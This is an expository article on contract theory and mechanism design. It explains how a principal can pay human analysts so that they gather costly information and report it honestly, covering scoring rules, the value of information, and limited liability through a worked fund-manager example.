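# Paying several agents to gather costly information and report it truthfully

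## The problem, its parts and a running example

A fund manager considering an investment in a company can hire two analysts to study it separately. Each analyst spends time on research and sends in a report, and the manager reads both before deciding. *Online Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti, 2023) uses this case to introduce a problem that comes up wherever people buy advice. The buyer can't see how hard the adviser worked or what the adviser found, so an analyst who did no research can still send in a confident report.

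Economists call this problem delegated expertise. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) trace the subject to papers that Lambert, Demski and Sappington, and Osband published between 1986 and 1989. The subject belongs to contract theory, the study of how to pay people whose actions the payer cannot fully observe, and to mechanism design, the study of rules that give people with private information a reason to share it.

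The principal must make a decision, and hires and pays agents to gather information. Many papers call the agents experts. The right decision depends on an unknown fact, called the state. A signal is what an agent privately learns about the state, and a report is what the agent tells the principal, which may differ from the signal.

Buying information differs from buying output. A firm can reward a salesperson for high sales because harder work raises sales, but an analyst's harder work does not improve the company being analyzed. Xia (2025) points out in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* that a bonus that depends only on the state gives an agent no reason to work, because the agent has no control over the state. The payment has to depend on how the agent's report compares with something else.

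### The order of events

Most models in this literature share one sequence.

1. The principal announces how payments will depend on the reports and on anything else that will be known by payday, and commits to that rule. In some schemes the principal also tells each agent privately how hard to work.
2. Each agent chooses an effort level, which nobody else sees.
3. Each agent privately observes a signal. More effort makes the signal more accurate.
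4. Each agent sends a report.
5. The principal takes the decision.
6. The principal pays the agents. If the state has come to light by then, the payments can depend on it.

The models differ mainly in how effort affects what an agent learns. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026), an agent either works and learns the exact answer to an assigned question, or shirks and can report only an uninformed guess. Whitmeyer and Zhang let the agent choose freely both how much to learn and what to learn about. In *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021), which falls between these two, more effort makes a yes-or-no signal more accurate, along a continuous range from useless to perfect. The running example uses Azrieli's version because it is simple enough to work through by hand.

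### The running example

The company's value will either rise or fall. Before any research, everyone gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, called the prior. The manager's decision is worth 100 if it is right (buying before a rise or staying out before a fall) and 0 if it is wrong. Payments and effort costs are in the same units.

An agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 0.5 and then sees the correct signal, "up" or "down", with probability 0.5 + e. Effort costs the agent 10e². With no effort, the signal is correct half the time. At e = 0.5, it is always correct, and the effort costs 2.5. The target throughout is e = 0.25, which gives an accuracy of 3/4 at a cost of 0.625. This target is a convention for comparing payment schemes at equal accuracy. A manager free to choose would ask for more effort, because it costs so little relative to the 100 at stake.

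An agent's posterior is its belief after seeing a signal. At the target effort, a rise and an "up" signal occur together with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, while a fall and an "up" signal occur together with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. An agent who sees "up" therefore assigns probability (3/8) ÷ (3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4 to a rise. With an even prior, the posterior probability that the signal is right equals the signal's accuracy.

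With two agents, the example also assumes that their signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the state is known, one agent's signal gives no further information about the other's. Before the state is known, each signal helps to predict the other because both tend to match the state. Two agents at the target effort are both right with probability 9/16 and both wrong with probability 1/16, so they agree with probability 5/8, compared with 1/2 for two fair coin tosses. Conditional independence fails if both analysts rely on the same misleading earnings statement, since they will then tend to make the same mistake.

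### Why hidden effort and hidden signals are worse together

Suppose there is only one analyst, and the truth becomes known before the manager pays. If the manager could see the analyst's effort and only the signal were hidden, a flat fee of 0.625 for the target effort would be enough. The analyst does not care what the manager decides and earns the same whatever the report, so the analyst has no reason to lie. Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, make this point about unbiased experts in general and add that the flat fee stops working once effort is hidden, because the expert can collect it without learning anything.

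In the reverse case, the manager can see the signal but not the effort. Suppose the manager pays 7 when the signal is "up" and the value rises, 3 when the signal is "down" and the value falls, and nothing when the signal is wrong. The two states are equally likely, so a correct signal earns 5 on average, and an analyst with effort e expects a net payoff of 5(0.5 + e) − 10e². This is greatest when the marginal pay from effort, 5, equals its marginal cost, 20e, which gives the target effort of e = 0.25.

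When both are hidden, the manager has to pay on the report instead of the signal, and the same 7-and-3 scheme fails.

| What the analyst does | Expected pay | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at e = 0.25 and reports honestly | 3.75 | 0.625 | 3.125 |
| Does no work and honestly reports the coin-toss signal | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Works at e = 0.25 and always reports "up" | 3.50 | 0.625 | 2.875 |
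| Does no work and always reports "up" | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |

The analyst's best plan is to both shirk and lie, by skipping the research and writing "up" every time. Either shirking or lying alone would cost the analyst money, so a manager who checked each temptation separately would wrongly conclude that the scheme was sound.

Paying 5 for a correct report of either kind solves the problem. The reward for honest work is unchanged, but an invented report is now right half the time and earns only 2.5 on average. Gromb and Martimort show, for an expert who either buys a signal or does not, that removing the temptation to stay uninformed and invent a report also removes the temptation to work and then lie. Someone who intends to report "up" whatever the signal has no reason to pay for it. But removing the temptation to lie after working does not ensure that the analyst works. Under the 7-and-3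 scheme, an analyst who has done the work does best to report honestly after either signal, yet the scheme still fails because it leaves the temptation to invent a report.

In Azrieli's model, three conditions are enough to rule out every deviation. An honest agent must prefer the target effort to any other effort, and must prefer honest work to each of two lazy plans, always reporting one signal or always reporting the other. Azrieli studies payments that depend only on reports. With such payments, if one state is more likely than the other, one lazy plan is attractive enough that the principal must pay strictly more than if the signals were visible. When the states are equally likely, as in the running example, this extra cost disappears, so the principal's problem is slightly easier than it would be in most real cases.

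### Honesty, obedience and the revelation principle

A scheme is incentive compatible if each agent does best by working as asked and reporting honestly, provided that the others do so too. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, splits the requirement into honesty about private information and obedience in hidden actions. Economists call the difficulty of securing honesty adverse selection, and the difficulty of securing obedience moral hazard. For an agent whose target effort is e, both requirements fit into one inequality:

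expected pay from (e, honest reports) − c(e) ≥ expected pay from (e′, r) − c(e′)

Here c is the cost of effort, and the inequality must hold for every combination of alternative effort e′ and reporting rule r. A reporting rule is a plan for what to say after each signal. With two possible signals there are four rules: report honestly, always say "up", always say "down", or say the opposite of the signal.

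It is enough to look only at schemes in which people tell the truth, because a manager could not do better with one in which analysts exaggerate and the manager learns to discount what they write. By the revelation principle, for any result that participants reach in equilibrium, meaning that each is doing the best they can given what the others do, there is a scheme that reaches the same result with everyone honest and obedient.

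Suppose that under some existing arrangement an analyst who sees "up" writes "strong buy", and one who sees "down" writes "hold". Suppose also that the manager asks for forty hours of research and the analyst works twenty. The manager can replace this arrangement with one that asks for twenty hours and the plain signal, translates "up" into "strong buy" and "down" into "hold", and then decides and pays exactly as before. If the analyst could gain under the new arrangement by misreporting the signal or working a different number of hours, the analyst could have gained from the same change under the old one, and would already have made it.

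Gibbard published a first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists later extended it independently. Myerson published the form with hidden actions, which this problem needs, in 1982. The principle replaces a search over every conceivable arrangement with a search over payment rules that satisfy a list of inequalities. Cacciamani and colleagues use it to compute the best scheme for several agents. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its account of the work behind that year's economics prize, warns against treating the honest scheme as a description of real institutions. Researchers solve the simpler problem first and then translate the answer into something people might use.

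The principle establishes that honest work is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. This matters a good deal with several agents. Azrieli notes that when pay depends on whether reports match, the agents can also all send the same report without gathering any information. Ichihashi and colleagues therefore look for payments under which rational agents have no choice but to work.

### Limited liability, rent and the first best

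The benchmark for every scheme is the first best, the outcome the principal would reach by observing effort and signals directly. The manager would then pay each analyst the cost of the work, 0.625. Under the scheme that pays 5 for a correct report, the analyst is right three times in four, so the expected pay is 3.75, six times the cost of the work. The analyst's rent, which is expected pay minus the cost of the effort, is 3.125.

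The rent depends on the manager being unable to charge the analyst, as well as on hidden effort and hidden signals. If the manager could charge the analyst 3.125 upfront and then pay 5 for a correct report, the analyst would net 1.875 from a correct report and lose 3.125 from a wrong one. Being right would still be worth 5 more than being wrong, so the analyst would have as much reason to work and be honest as before. The expected payment would be 3/4 × 1.875 − 1/4 × 3.125 = 0.625, which is the first-best cost.

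Limited liability prevents this by requiring every payment to the agent to be zero or more. The rule describes most advisers fairly well, since few analysts would accept a job in which an honest mistake left them in debt. Whitmeyer and Zhang generalize the calculation, proving that the principal can obtain any information at its first-best cost if payments can be negative and the agent is risk neutral, meaning that the agent cares only about the average payment and not how much it varies. This holds even if the agent may walk away after doing the research. It fails if the agent is risk averse, because the agent then wants compensation for the risk of variable pay. In the running example, the agents are risk neutral and have limited liability, so the rent accounts for the entire gap between what the principal pays and the first-best cost.

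### Two questions that sort the designs

The state is contractible if it becomes known before the agents are paid and can be proved well enough for a contract to refer to it. The principal can then pay each agent using a scoring rule, which sets the payment based on the agent's report and the observed state. Whitmeyer and Zhang give the example of baseball scouts, who collect a bonus if a player they recommended makes it to a team.

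Often the principal learns the truth too late or never, and must instead compare the agents' reports with one another. Azrieli's examples include an expert who assesses a policy against global warming, a pollster who estimates public sentiment and a referee who judges a paper for a journal. Other cases are intermediate. Xia describes a consultant who forecasts a new product's long-run profit and wants to be paid years before that profit is known, so the firm can check the forecast only against early sales and customer surveys. In Gromb and Martimort's model, the truth is revealed only if the project goes ahead, so a recommendation to reject it is never tested.

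In the running example, the agents care only about money, not about the decision itself. But an analyst who owns shares in the company gains if the manager buys, so the payments then have to outweigh that interest as well as the cost of the research.

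## What the reports are worth to the decision

Before setting any payments, the manager needs to know how much honest reports would improve the decision, because there is no point in paying more than that improvement is worth. The improvement depends on the decision as well as the accuracy of the reports. A second report can be worthless for one decision and useful for another, even when the analysts and their signals are the same.

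### From reports to a decision

The manager uses Bayes' rule to turn the reports into a posterior. The arithmetic is simplest with odds. An analyst with accuracy 3/4 is three times as likely to see "up" before a rise as before a fall, so an honest "up" report multiplies the odds of a rise by 3, and a "down" report divides them by 3. If the signals are conditionally independent, the manager can apply these steps one after another:

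posterior odds of a rise = prior odds × 3^(number of "up" reports − number of "down" reports)

If the manager starts from even odds, one "up" report raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4, and two raise them to 9 to 1, or 9/10. One report of each kind leaves the odds even. A more accurate analyst's report has a larger multiplier, such as 7 for an accuracy of 7/8. If both analysts relied on the same misleading earnings statement, multiplying twice would count that evidence twice and leave the manager too confident.

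The manager then takes the action with the highest expected payoff at the posterior. If q is the probability of a rise, buying is worth 100q and staying out is worth 100(1 − q). The value function v(q) is the payoff the manager expects from the better of the two:

v(q) = max{100q, 100(1 − q)}

The graph of v is a V, with a low point of 50 at q = 1/2. For any other decision, each action has a straight line, and v(q) is the height of the highest line at q. This curve is always convex, meaning that a straight segment joining two points on it never passes below the curve.

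Information can't hurt because of convexity. Before the report arrives, the manager expects a posterior of 3/4 half the time and 1/4 half the time, which averages to the prior of 1/2. Posteriors always average to the prior, and the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at their average. Intuitively, the manager can always ignore a report and do as well as before.

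De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information has no value exactly when some action that was best under the manager's prior beliefs stays best after every possible report. The manager can then do just as well by taking that action without reading the reports.

### Why the second report adds nothing

With no report, the manager expects 50. One report of accuracy 3/4 raises this to 75, because the manager follows it and is right three times in four. With two such reports, the analysts agree with probability 5/8, and the manager is then right nine times in ten. They disagree with probability 3/8, and the manager is back to a coin toss:

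5/8 × 90 + 3/8 × 50 = 75

The second report adds nothing, because buying is still a best choice after a first "up", whatever the second report is. A second "up" strengthens the case for buying, and a "down" makes the manager indifferent. A third report breaks the ties. The manager then follows the majority, which is right with probability 27/64 + 27/64 = 54/64, and expects 84.375.

The second report adds exactly zero because the prior is even. If the manager started with a 60% probability of a rise, one report would still give 75, but two would give 78.75. After a first "down", a second "up" would return the manager to 60% and change the decision from staying out to buying.

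The number of available actions matters too. Azrieli shows this with three decisions, rescaled here to the running example's units. The first is the choice between buying and staying out. With two analysts and an even prior, its expected payoff is 50 + 100 × max{e₁, e₂}, which depends only on the effort of the harder-working analyst. The second is a choice between a safe option that pays 0 and a risky one that gains or loses 100. Its value function differs from the first's by a straight line, so every set of reports adds the same amount to both.

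In the third decision, the manager chooses what share a of the fund to invest, from 0 to 1. The payoff is 100 − 100(1 − a)² if the value rises and 100 − 100a² if it falls. The best share equals the probability q of a rise, which gives an expected payoff of v(q) = 100 − 100q(1 − q). This curve has no straight stretches, so any report that moves the manager's belief also changes the best share and has some value.

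| Honest reports of accuracy 3/4 | Buy or stay out | Choose a share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 |
| One | 75 | 81.25 |
| Two | 75 | 85 |
| Three | 84.375 | 87.95 |

When the analysts agree, the manager who chooses a share can go from 3/4 to 9/10, and when they disagree can retreat to 1/2. Both adjustments are useful, and neither is open to a manager who can only buy or stay out. (Even that manager may want a second report as a check on the first analyst's honesty.)

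Economists call two reports substitutes if having one lowers the other's value, and complements if having one raises it. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, note that the same two reports can be either, depending on the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, show what determines which they are. A first report can lower a second one's value by settling the decision, and can raise it by moving beliefs to where the second would matter more. They prove that the lowering effect vanishes if a single action remains best after every possible first report. So a report that is useless by itself never lowers the next one's value, and may raise it.

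Both effects appear in the running example. The first report lowers the value of the second from 25 to 0. But once the manager has the first report, adding the second raises the value of the third from 0 to 9.375, because it creates ties that the third can break. A manager who valued reports one at a time would stop after the first and not discover that the other two are valuable together.

### Reports that are better for every decision

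When the manager chooses between buying and staying out, one analyst with accuracy 0.8 gives the manager 80, compared with 75 from two analysts with accuracy 0.75 each. When the manager chooses a share, the single analyst gives 84 and the pair gives 85. The better option depends on the decision, so a manager has to know which decision the reports are for before choosing between them.

Some sources of information can be ranked without knowing which decision they will be used for. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source as more informative than another if it allows at least as good a result in every decision problem. To test this, it is enough to check whether someone who has only the first source could imitate the second by adding noise.

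Someone with a report from an analyst of accuracy 7/8 can roll a die and reverse the report whenever the die shows a six. The altered report is right with probability 7/8 × 5/6 + 1/8 × 1/6 = 3/4, so the 7/8 report is at least as useful as a 3/4 report in any decision. Blackwell proved that one source is always more informative than another if its reports can be randomly altered in this way to reproduce the other's, and he proved the converse for two states. Later proofs of the general equivalence covered only experiments with finitely many outcomes, a restriction that *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed.

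In terms of beliefs, the more informative source spreads the posteriors further from the prior while keeping the same average. A wider spread of this kind never lowers the average of a convex function, such as the value function. With two states, the sources can be compared by plotting, for each one, the probability that the posterior is at or below each level. The more informative source has at least as much area under its curve up to every level.

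Combining conditionally independent sources preserves the ordering. If one analyst becomes more informative and the other stays the same, the pair becomes more informative too. More effort by any agent therefore never makes the reports less valuable, whatever the decision. This does not settle how to divide a fixed total of effort among the agents.

### Uneven accuracies are more informative

Azrieli proves that dividing effort equally gives the least information. To compare two groups of agents, Azrieli ranks each group's agents from most to least effort and adds up their efforts in that order, counting any missing agents in the smaller group as zero effort. If the first group's running total is at least as large as the second's at every step, a condition called weak majorization, the first group is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

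The total effort is 1/2 in every row below. Efforts of 3/8 and 1/8 have running totals of 3/8 and 1/2. Two efforts of 1/4 have running totals of 1/4 and 1/2, so the uneven pair is more informative. Three efforts of 1/6 are the least informative.

| Accuracies | Buy or stay out | Choose a share |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 and 5/8 | 87.5 | 89.37 |
| 3/4 and 3/4 | 75 | 85 |
| 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3 | 74.07 | 81.89 |

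Most of the difference comes from cases where the two analysts disagree. Their reports cancel out if they are equally accurate, but if their accuracies are 7/8 and 5/8, the manager sides with the better analyst and is right with probability 21/26, or about 0.81.

The proof turns an uneven group into a more even one through a series of transfers, each of which shifts some effort from one agent to another who is working less. Each transfer changes only two agents, so Blackwell's result on combining sources lets us ignore the others. The remaining step is to show that a transfer makes those two agents less informative as a pair.

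With an even prior and efforts e₁ ≥ e₂, the possible outcomes are:

| | Probability | Distance of the posterior from 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The reports agree | 1/2 + 2e₁e₂ | (e₁ + e₂) ÷ (1 + 4e₁e₂) |
| The reports disagree | 1/2 − 2e₁e₂ | (e₁ − e₂) ÷ (1 − 4e₁e₂) |

Suppose the manager makes the efforts less equal while keeping their sum fixed. The product e₁e₂ falls, so agreement becomes rarer but more convincing. Agreement contributes its probability times its distance to the average distance, which equals (e₁ + e₂)/2 and doesn't change. Disagreement contributes (e₁ − e₂)/2, which grows, so the average distance rises. Azrieli completes the proof by checking the area condition at each of the four possible posteriors.

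The two contributions sum to e₁, the effort of the better analyst. The expected payoff from choosing between buying and staying out is 50 plus 100 times the average distance from 1/2, which is why the second analyst's effort does not appear in that formula.

The theorem holds for every prior and every decision, but only for signals with two possible values that are equally accurate in both states. Azrieli reports that two natural ways to extend it to other signals both fail. The theorem also leaves out the cost of effort. An analyst's cost rises faster than effort does, which favors dividing the effort equally, so the theorem alone doesn't determine how many agents to hire or how hard each should work.

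### Why a little information may be worth nothing

In the running example, even slight effort by a single analyst raises the manager's expected payoff, which is 50 + 100e. This is unusual, because Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information is eventually useful, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range. Someone who pays a fixed price per unit will therefore buy either a substantial amount or none.

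Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain what the result requires. The best action must not jump when beliefs change slightly, and the signals must not become informative too abruptly as effort rises from zero. The even prior violates the first condition because the manager starts out indifferent, so even the faintest hint tips the decision. One of their counterexamples has the same structure, with two equally likely states and a best action that jumps from one extreme to the other.

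Suppose instead that the manager starts with an 80% probability of a rise, or odds of 4 to 1. With no report, the manager buys and expects 80. A "down" report of accuracy 3/4 reduces the odds to 4 to 3, and the manager still buys, so the report is worth nothing. The same is true at every accuracy up to 0.8, so a single analyst's effort is wasted if it is below 0.3. But two "down" reports of accuracy 3/4 bring the odds to 4 to 9, and the manager stays out. With two analysts, the expected payoff is 86.25, so the reports are worth 6.25 together, although either alone is worth nothing.

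When the manager chooses a share, the loss is less stark. Starting from an even prior, a single analyst with effort e gives 75 + 100e². An effort of 0.05 adds only 0.25, compared with 5 in the choice between buying and staying out. De Lara and Gossner find the same pattern in a model of insurance. A small piece of news is worth nothing to someone who is clearly better off uninsured. For someone on the verge of buying, its value is proportional to the size of the change in belief. For someone already insured and adjusting their cover, its value is proportional to the square of that change, which is much smaller.

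Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested a consequence of this in the laboratory. Students in Guatemala and the United States guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Each jar held 60 balls of its own color and 40 of the other. The students received four free draws and could buy up to five more. The experimenters varied how many of the free draws came before the decision to buy.

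Someone who has seen three red balls and one blue gains nothing by buying one or two more, because even two blue balls would only produce a tie. Someone who has seen two red balls and expects two more free draws has the same belief about the jar, but one purchased ball could be decisive. As the theory predicts, when free draws were still to come, participants whose early draws favored one color bought more, and those whose early draws were evenly split bought less.

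The result also depends on what kind of information is available. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and lets the decision maker choose the most useful information of each amount. The first small amount then always has a positive marginal value. The manager who starts at 80% could ask for a search for proof of fraud instead of a general opinion. If the search finds conclusive proof in a fraction p of the cases in which the value will fall, and never otherwise, the manager expects 80 + 20p. This is more than 80 even when p is small, because finding proof would change the decision.

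## Paying one agent when the truth later comes out

When the truth comes out before payday, the manager can use a scoring rule. A simple one pays the analyst 5 for a correct "up" or "down". The manager can also ask the analyst to report a probability r of a rise, and base the payment on r and on whether the rise happens.

### Honest reports and a convex curve

A scoring rule is proper if an agent who wants the highest expected payment does best to report exactly what it believes, whatever that is. Write S(r, rise) and S(r, fall) for the payments after a report of r. An analyst who believes that a rise has probability q and reports r expects

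q × S(r, rise) + (1 − q) × S(r, fall)

For a fixed report, the analyst's expected pay is a straight line in q. Under a proper rule, honest reporting earns the highest of these lines at every q, so the honest analyst's expected pay, G(q), is convex for the same reason that the manager's value function is. In effect, the rule gives the analyst a decision problem in which the reports are the actions.

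The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex curve G and draw its tangent at r. If the value rises, pay the height of the tangent at q = 1, and if it falls, pay the height at q = 0:

S(r, rise) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, fall) = G(r) − rG′(r)

If an analyst believes q and reports r, the expected payment is then the height at q of the tangent drawn at r. Tangents to a convex curve never pass above it, so no report pays more in expectation than r = q. Designing a proper rule therefore amounts to choosing a convex curve. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) traces this correspondence to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

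The curve also gives the reward for research. An analyst who does no work still holds the prior p and expects G(p). An analyst who works will hold some posterior Q and expects the average of G(Q). The difference is what Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call the information gain:

information gain = E[G(Q)] − G(p)

The analyst's expected gain in payment from gathering information is never negative, because G is convex. But the analyst works only if this gain exceeds the cost of the effort, and under a proper scoring rule it may be much smaller than that cost.

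### Two honest rules, one of which buys nothing

Paying 5 for a correct report is a proper rule if the manager treats any probability above 1/2 as "up" and any below as "down". Its curve is G(q) = 5 × max{q, 1 − q}, which is V-shaped with its lowest point at 1/2. An analyst who exerts effort e expects a payment of 2.5 + 5e and, as before, chooses e = 0.25.

The best-known proper rule is the quadratic one. With the same cap of 5, it pays 5(1 − (1 − r)²), where r is now the probability that the analyst gave to whatever actually happened. Someone who believes q and reports honestly expects

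G(q) = 5(1 − q(1 − q))

At effort e, the posterior q is either 1/2 + e or 1/2 − e, and in both cases q(1 − q) = 1/4 − e². The expected pay is therefore 3.75 + 5e². Effort adds 5e² to the analyst's expected pay but costs 10e², twice as much.

| | Pay 5 if right | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pay with no work | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Expected pay at the target effort | 3.75 | 4.06 |
| Information gain at the target effort | 1.25 | 0.31 |
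| Cost of the target effort | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Effort the analyst chooses | 0.25 | 0 |
| What the manager pays on average | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The manager spends the same under both rules, but gets a report of accuracy 3/4 under one and a truthful statement that the odds are even under the other.

Making the quadratic payments larger doesn't solve this neatly. If the cap is K instead of 5, the analyst's net payoff is 0.75K + (K − 10)e². The analyst makes no effort when K is below 10 and works as hard as possible when K is above 10. When K is exactly 10, every effort level gives the same net payoff, so the analyst is willing to choose the target, but the expected payment is 8.125.

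Much of that payment is unnecessary. With K = 10 and the target effort, the analyst reports 3/4 or 1/4, and receives 9.375 when the report leans the right way and 4.375 when it doesn't. If the manager accepts only those two reports and deducts 4.375 from every payment, the analyst receives 5 for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one.

For reports to be honest, G must be convex, but its height doesn't matter. The analyst's effort depends on how far G rises between the prior and the posteriors, and the manager's cost depends on how high G already is at the prior. The V motivates effort well and keeps the cost low, but it draws out less detail. Its sides are straight, so an analyst who believes 0.75 earns the same from reporting 0.6 or 0.9. The manager in the running example doesn't need that detail, because the target effort already determines how reliable an "up" report is. Li and colleagues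 note that mixing in a very small amount of a strictly convex rule makes the exact truth the only best report, with almost no loss of incentive.

### The strongest incentive under a cap

Li and colleagues look for the rule that gives the largest information gain when every payment must lie between zero and a cap. Their agent either does a fixed piece of research or does none. Without the cap, no rule would be best, since doubling all the payments doubles the gain.

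The best curve is always a V with its point at the prior. To see why, take any proper rule within the cap, keep the values of G at 0, p and 1, and replace the rest of the curve with two straight segments joining them. Pay at the prior is unchanged. Everywhere else the segments lie on or above the old curve, so expected pay after research can only go up. The segments are also no steeper at the two ends than the curve was, which keeps the new payments within the old limits. The largest possible gain is

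cap × E[max(Q − p, 0)] ÷ max(p, 1 − p)

With an even prior, accuracy 3/4 and a cap of 5, the largest expected gain from doing the research is 5 × 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1.25. Paying 5 for any correct report achieves this, so it is the best rule. With an 80% prior of a rise, the same rule gives the analyst no reason to do the research, because an analyst who sees "down" still thinks a rise more likely and reports "up" anyway. The best rule then pays 5 for a correct "down" and only 1.25 for a correct "up". Without research, the analyst expects 1 from either report. With research, the analyst correctly reports "up" with probability 0.6 and "down" with probability 0.15, and so expects 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.5. The gain of 0.5 still doesn't cover a research cost of 0.625, so the manager would have to raise the cap to 6.25.

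To build this rule, the principal needs to know the prior but not the signal's accuracy. The quadratic rule requires neither, which is its main attraction, but it can be much weaker. Li and colleagues prove that, with a cap of 1, the quadratic rule may give a gain as small as c² when the best rule gives c. The running example is one of these worst cases, where the best rule gives 1/4 and the quadratic rule gives 1/16. As the signal gets weaker, the quadratic rule gives a smaller fraction of the best gain. A principal who doesn't know the prior can't do much better, though, because no single rule guarantees a gain of more than 32c² across all the priors and signals for which the best gain is c.

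Customary payment rules fall further short of good ones when there are several questions. Li and colleagues came to the subject through peer grading, in which students mark one another's work and an instructor scores the marking. Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no items with even odds, and careful reading reveals the right mark on each item with probability 1/10, independently. If the instructor splits a maximum total payment of 5 across the items and pays for each correct mark, reading carefully raises expected pay by 0.25. If the student instead chooses one item to be scored on for the full 5, reading carefully raises expected pay by about 1.63, because it has a 65% chance of revealing at least one answer.

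Chen and Yu consider a principal who knows only that the agent's signal belongs to some set, and who wants the largest gain in the worst case. They cap the expected payment instead of each payment. If the set is finite, the best curve consists of flat pieces, and an efficient algorithm finds it. The familiar smooth rules work better when the agent can keep refining a forecast indefinitely, because a V-shaped curve rewards only information that could move the agent's belief across its point. Once the belief has moved away from that point, the curve must bend near the current belief to reward further refinement. For general estimates based on ever larger samples, the quadratic rule does best among smooth rules. For an agent who estimates a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly, the logarithmic rule does best. It pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Li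 and colleagues' cap excludes that rule because its penalties for confident mistakes have no limit. A principal who doesn't know even the set of possible signals can learn a good rule over many rounds of hiring.

### The cheapest payments for a given signal

A principal with no fixed cap may want to spend as little as possible. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, study this problem with limited liability as the only restriction on payments. So do Whitmeyer and Zhang in their analysis of limited liability, where the agent can choose any signal, at a cost that depends on the posteriors it produces.

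They prove that the principal can induce any signal that never leaves the agent completely certain, and that the signal determines most of the contract. In each state, the difference between the payments for two reports has to match the agent's marginal cost of learning, so the principal can choose only the overall level of pay in that state. If the agent has no attractive alternative job, the cheapest contract sets that level so that the smallest payment in each state is zero.

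In the running example, let a posterior of q cost the analyst 10(q − 1/2)², which reproduces the cost of 10e². To get the balanced research the manager wants, a correct report must pay exactly 5 more than a wrong one, whether a rise or a fall follows. Suppose the manager instead pays 6 for a correct "up" and 4 for a correct "down". If the analyst can choose only a level of accuracy, nothing changes, because the average is still 5 and the imbalance is too small to make inventing reports worthwhile. An analyst who can also choose what to look for will tilt the research toward the better-paid answer. The analyst's best plan is then a signal that says "up" 70% of the time. The chance of a rise is 65% when the signal says "up" and 15% when it says "down".

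Under the cheapest contract that induces effort e, a correct report pays 20e. Expected pay is therefore 20e(0.5 + e), and subtracting the effort cost leaves a rent of 10e + 10e², which is 3.125 at the target. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that this rent stops being a loss to the principal once the agent's alternative is good enough. If the analyst could earn 3.125 elsewhere, even a manager who saw everything would have to pay 0.625 + 3.125 = 3.75, the same as the contract's expected cost. If the analyst could earn only 1.1 elsewhere, the manager reaches the first-best cost only for efforts up to 0.1.

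### Making the agent bear the stake

When the principal can penalize the agent, an older remedy is to sell the agent the project. The agent pays a fixed fee, makes the decision and takes the resulting gain or loss, so the agent values information exactly as the principal would.

The manager must choose between a safe option that pays 0 and a risky one that gains or loses 100 with even odds. Full effort by the analyst costs 2.5, reveals the truth, and raises the expected payoff from 0 to 50. If the manager sells the project to the analyst for 47.5, the analyst works at full effort and expects 50 − 2.5 − 47.5 = 0, while the manager collects the entire surplus.

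The sale breaks down if the analyst can walk away after doing the research. If the analyst learns that the value will fall, they leave rather than pay 47.5 for a worthless project. If they learn that it will rise, they pay the fee and keep 52.5. On average, the analyst earns 23.75 after the cost of the research, and the manager receives half the agreed fee.

Whitmeyer and Zhang show that this failure is typical, and that a different contract avoids it. The manager can pay the analyst 50 less if the value rises and 50 more if it falls. The analyst can't influence the state, so the adjustment doesn't change the reward for research. The analyst is now left with 2.5 after either discovery, just enough to cover the effort, and has no reason to leave. A wrong decision would cost the analyst 97.5. Such an adjustment always exists for a risk-neutral agent, which is how Whitmeyer and Zhang reach the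 first best when penalties have no limit.

### Agents who dislike risk

All of this assumes that the agent cares only about average pay. Under the quadratic rule with a cap of 5, an analyst who believes the probability is 3/4 and reports it gets either 4.69 or 2.19, and 4.06 on average. Reporting 1/2 pays 3.75 for certain, which a risk-averse analyst may prefer. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use this example, with larger payments, to show that a rule can be proper for a risk-neutral agent but not for a risk-averse one. Earlier studies they survey found that risk-averse forecasters tend to move their reports toward 1/2.

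If the principal knows how risk averse the agent is, it can correct for this by applying the theory to utility instead of money. Liu and Saona assume that the agent's utility from a payment s is −e^(−θs), where a larger θ means more risk aversion. The agent then tries to minimize the average of e^(−θs), so a rule is proper exactly when these transformed payments come from the tangents of a concave curve. With two states, the best rule under a cap again has its kink at the prior.

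Without that knowledge, the choice is much narrower. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from rules under which the report makes no difference, the only rules that are proper for every θ pay a fixed higher amount if the state that the agent called more likely occurs, and a fixed lower amount otherwise. (Reports of complete certainty allow slight variations.) Paying 5 for a correct report therefore keeps any of these agents honest. The rule for the 80% prior, which pays 5 for a correct "down" and 1.25 for a correct "up", fails for some of them. After a "down" signal, a rise is still more likely than not, so a very cautious analyst will write "up" to secure the smaller but likelier payment.

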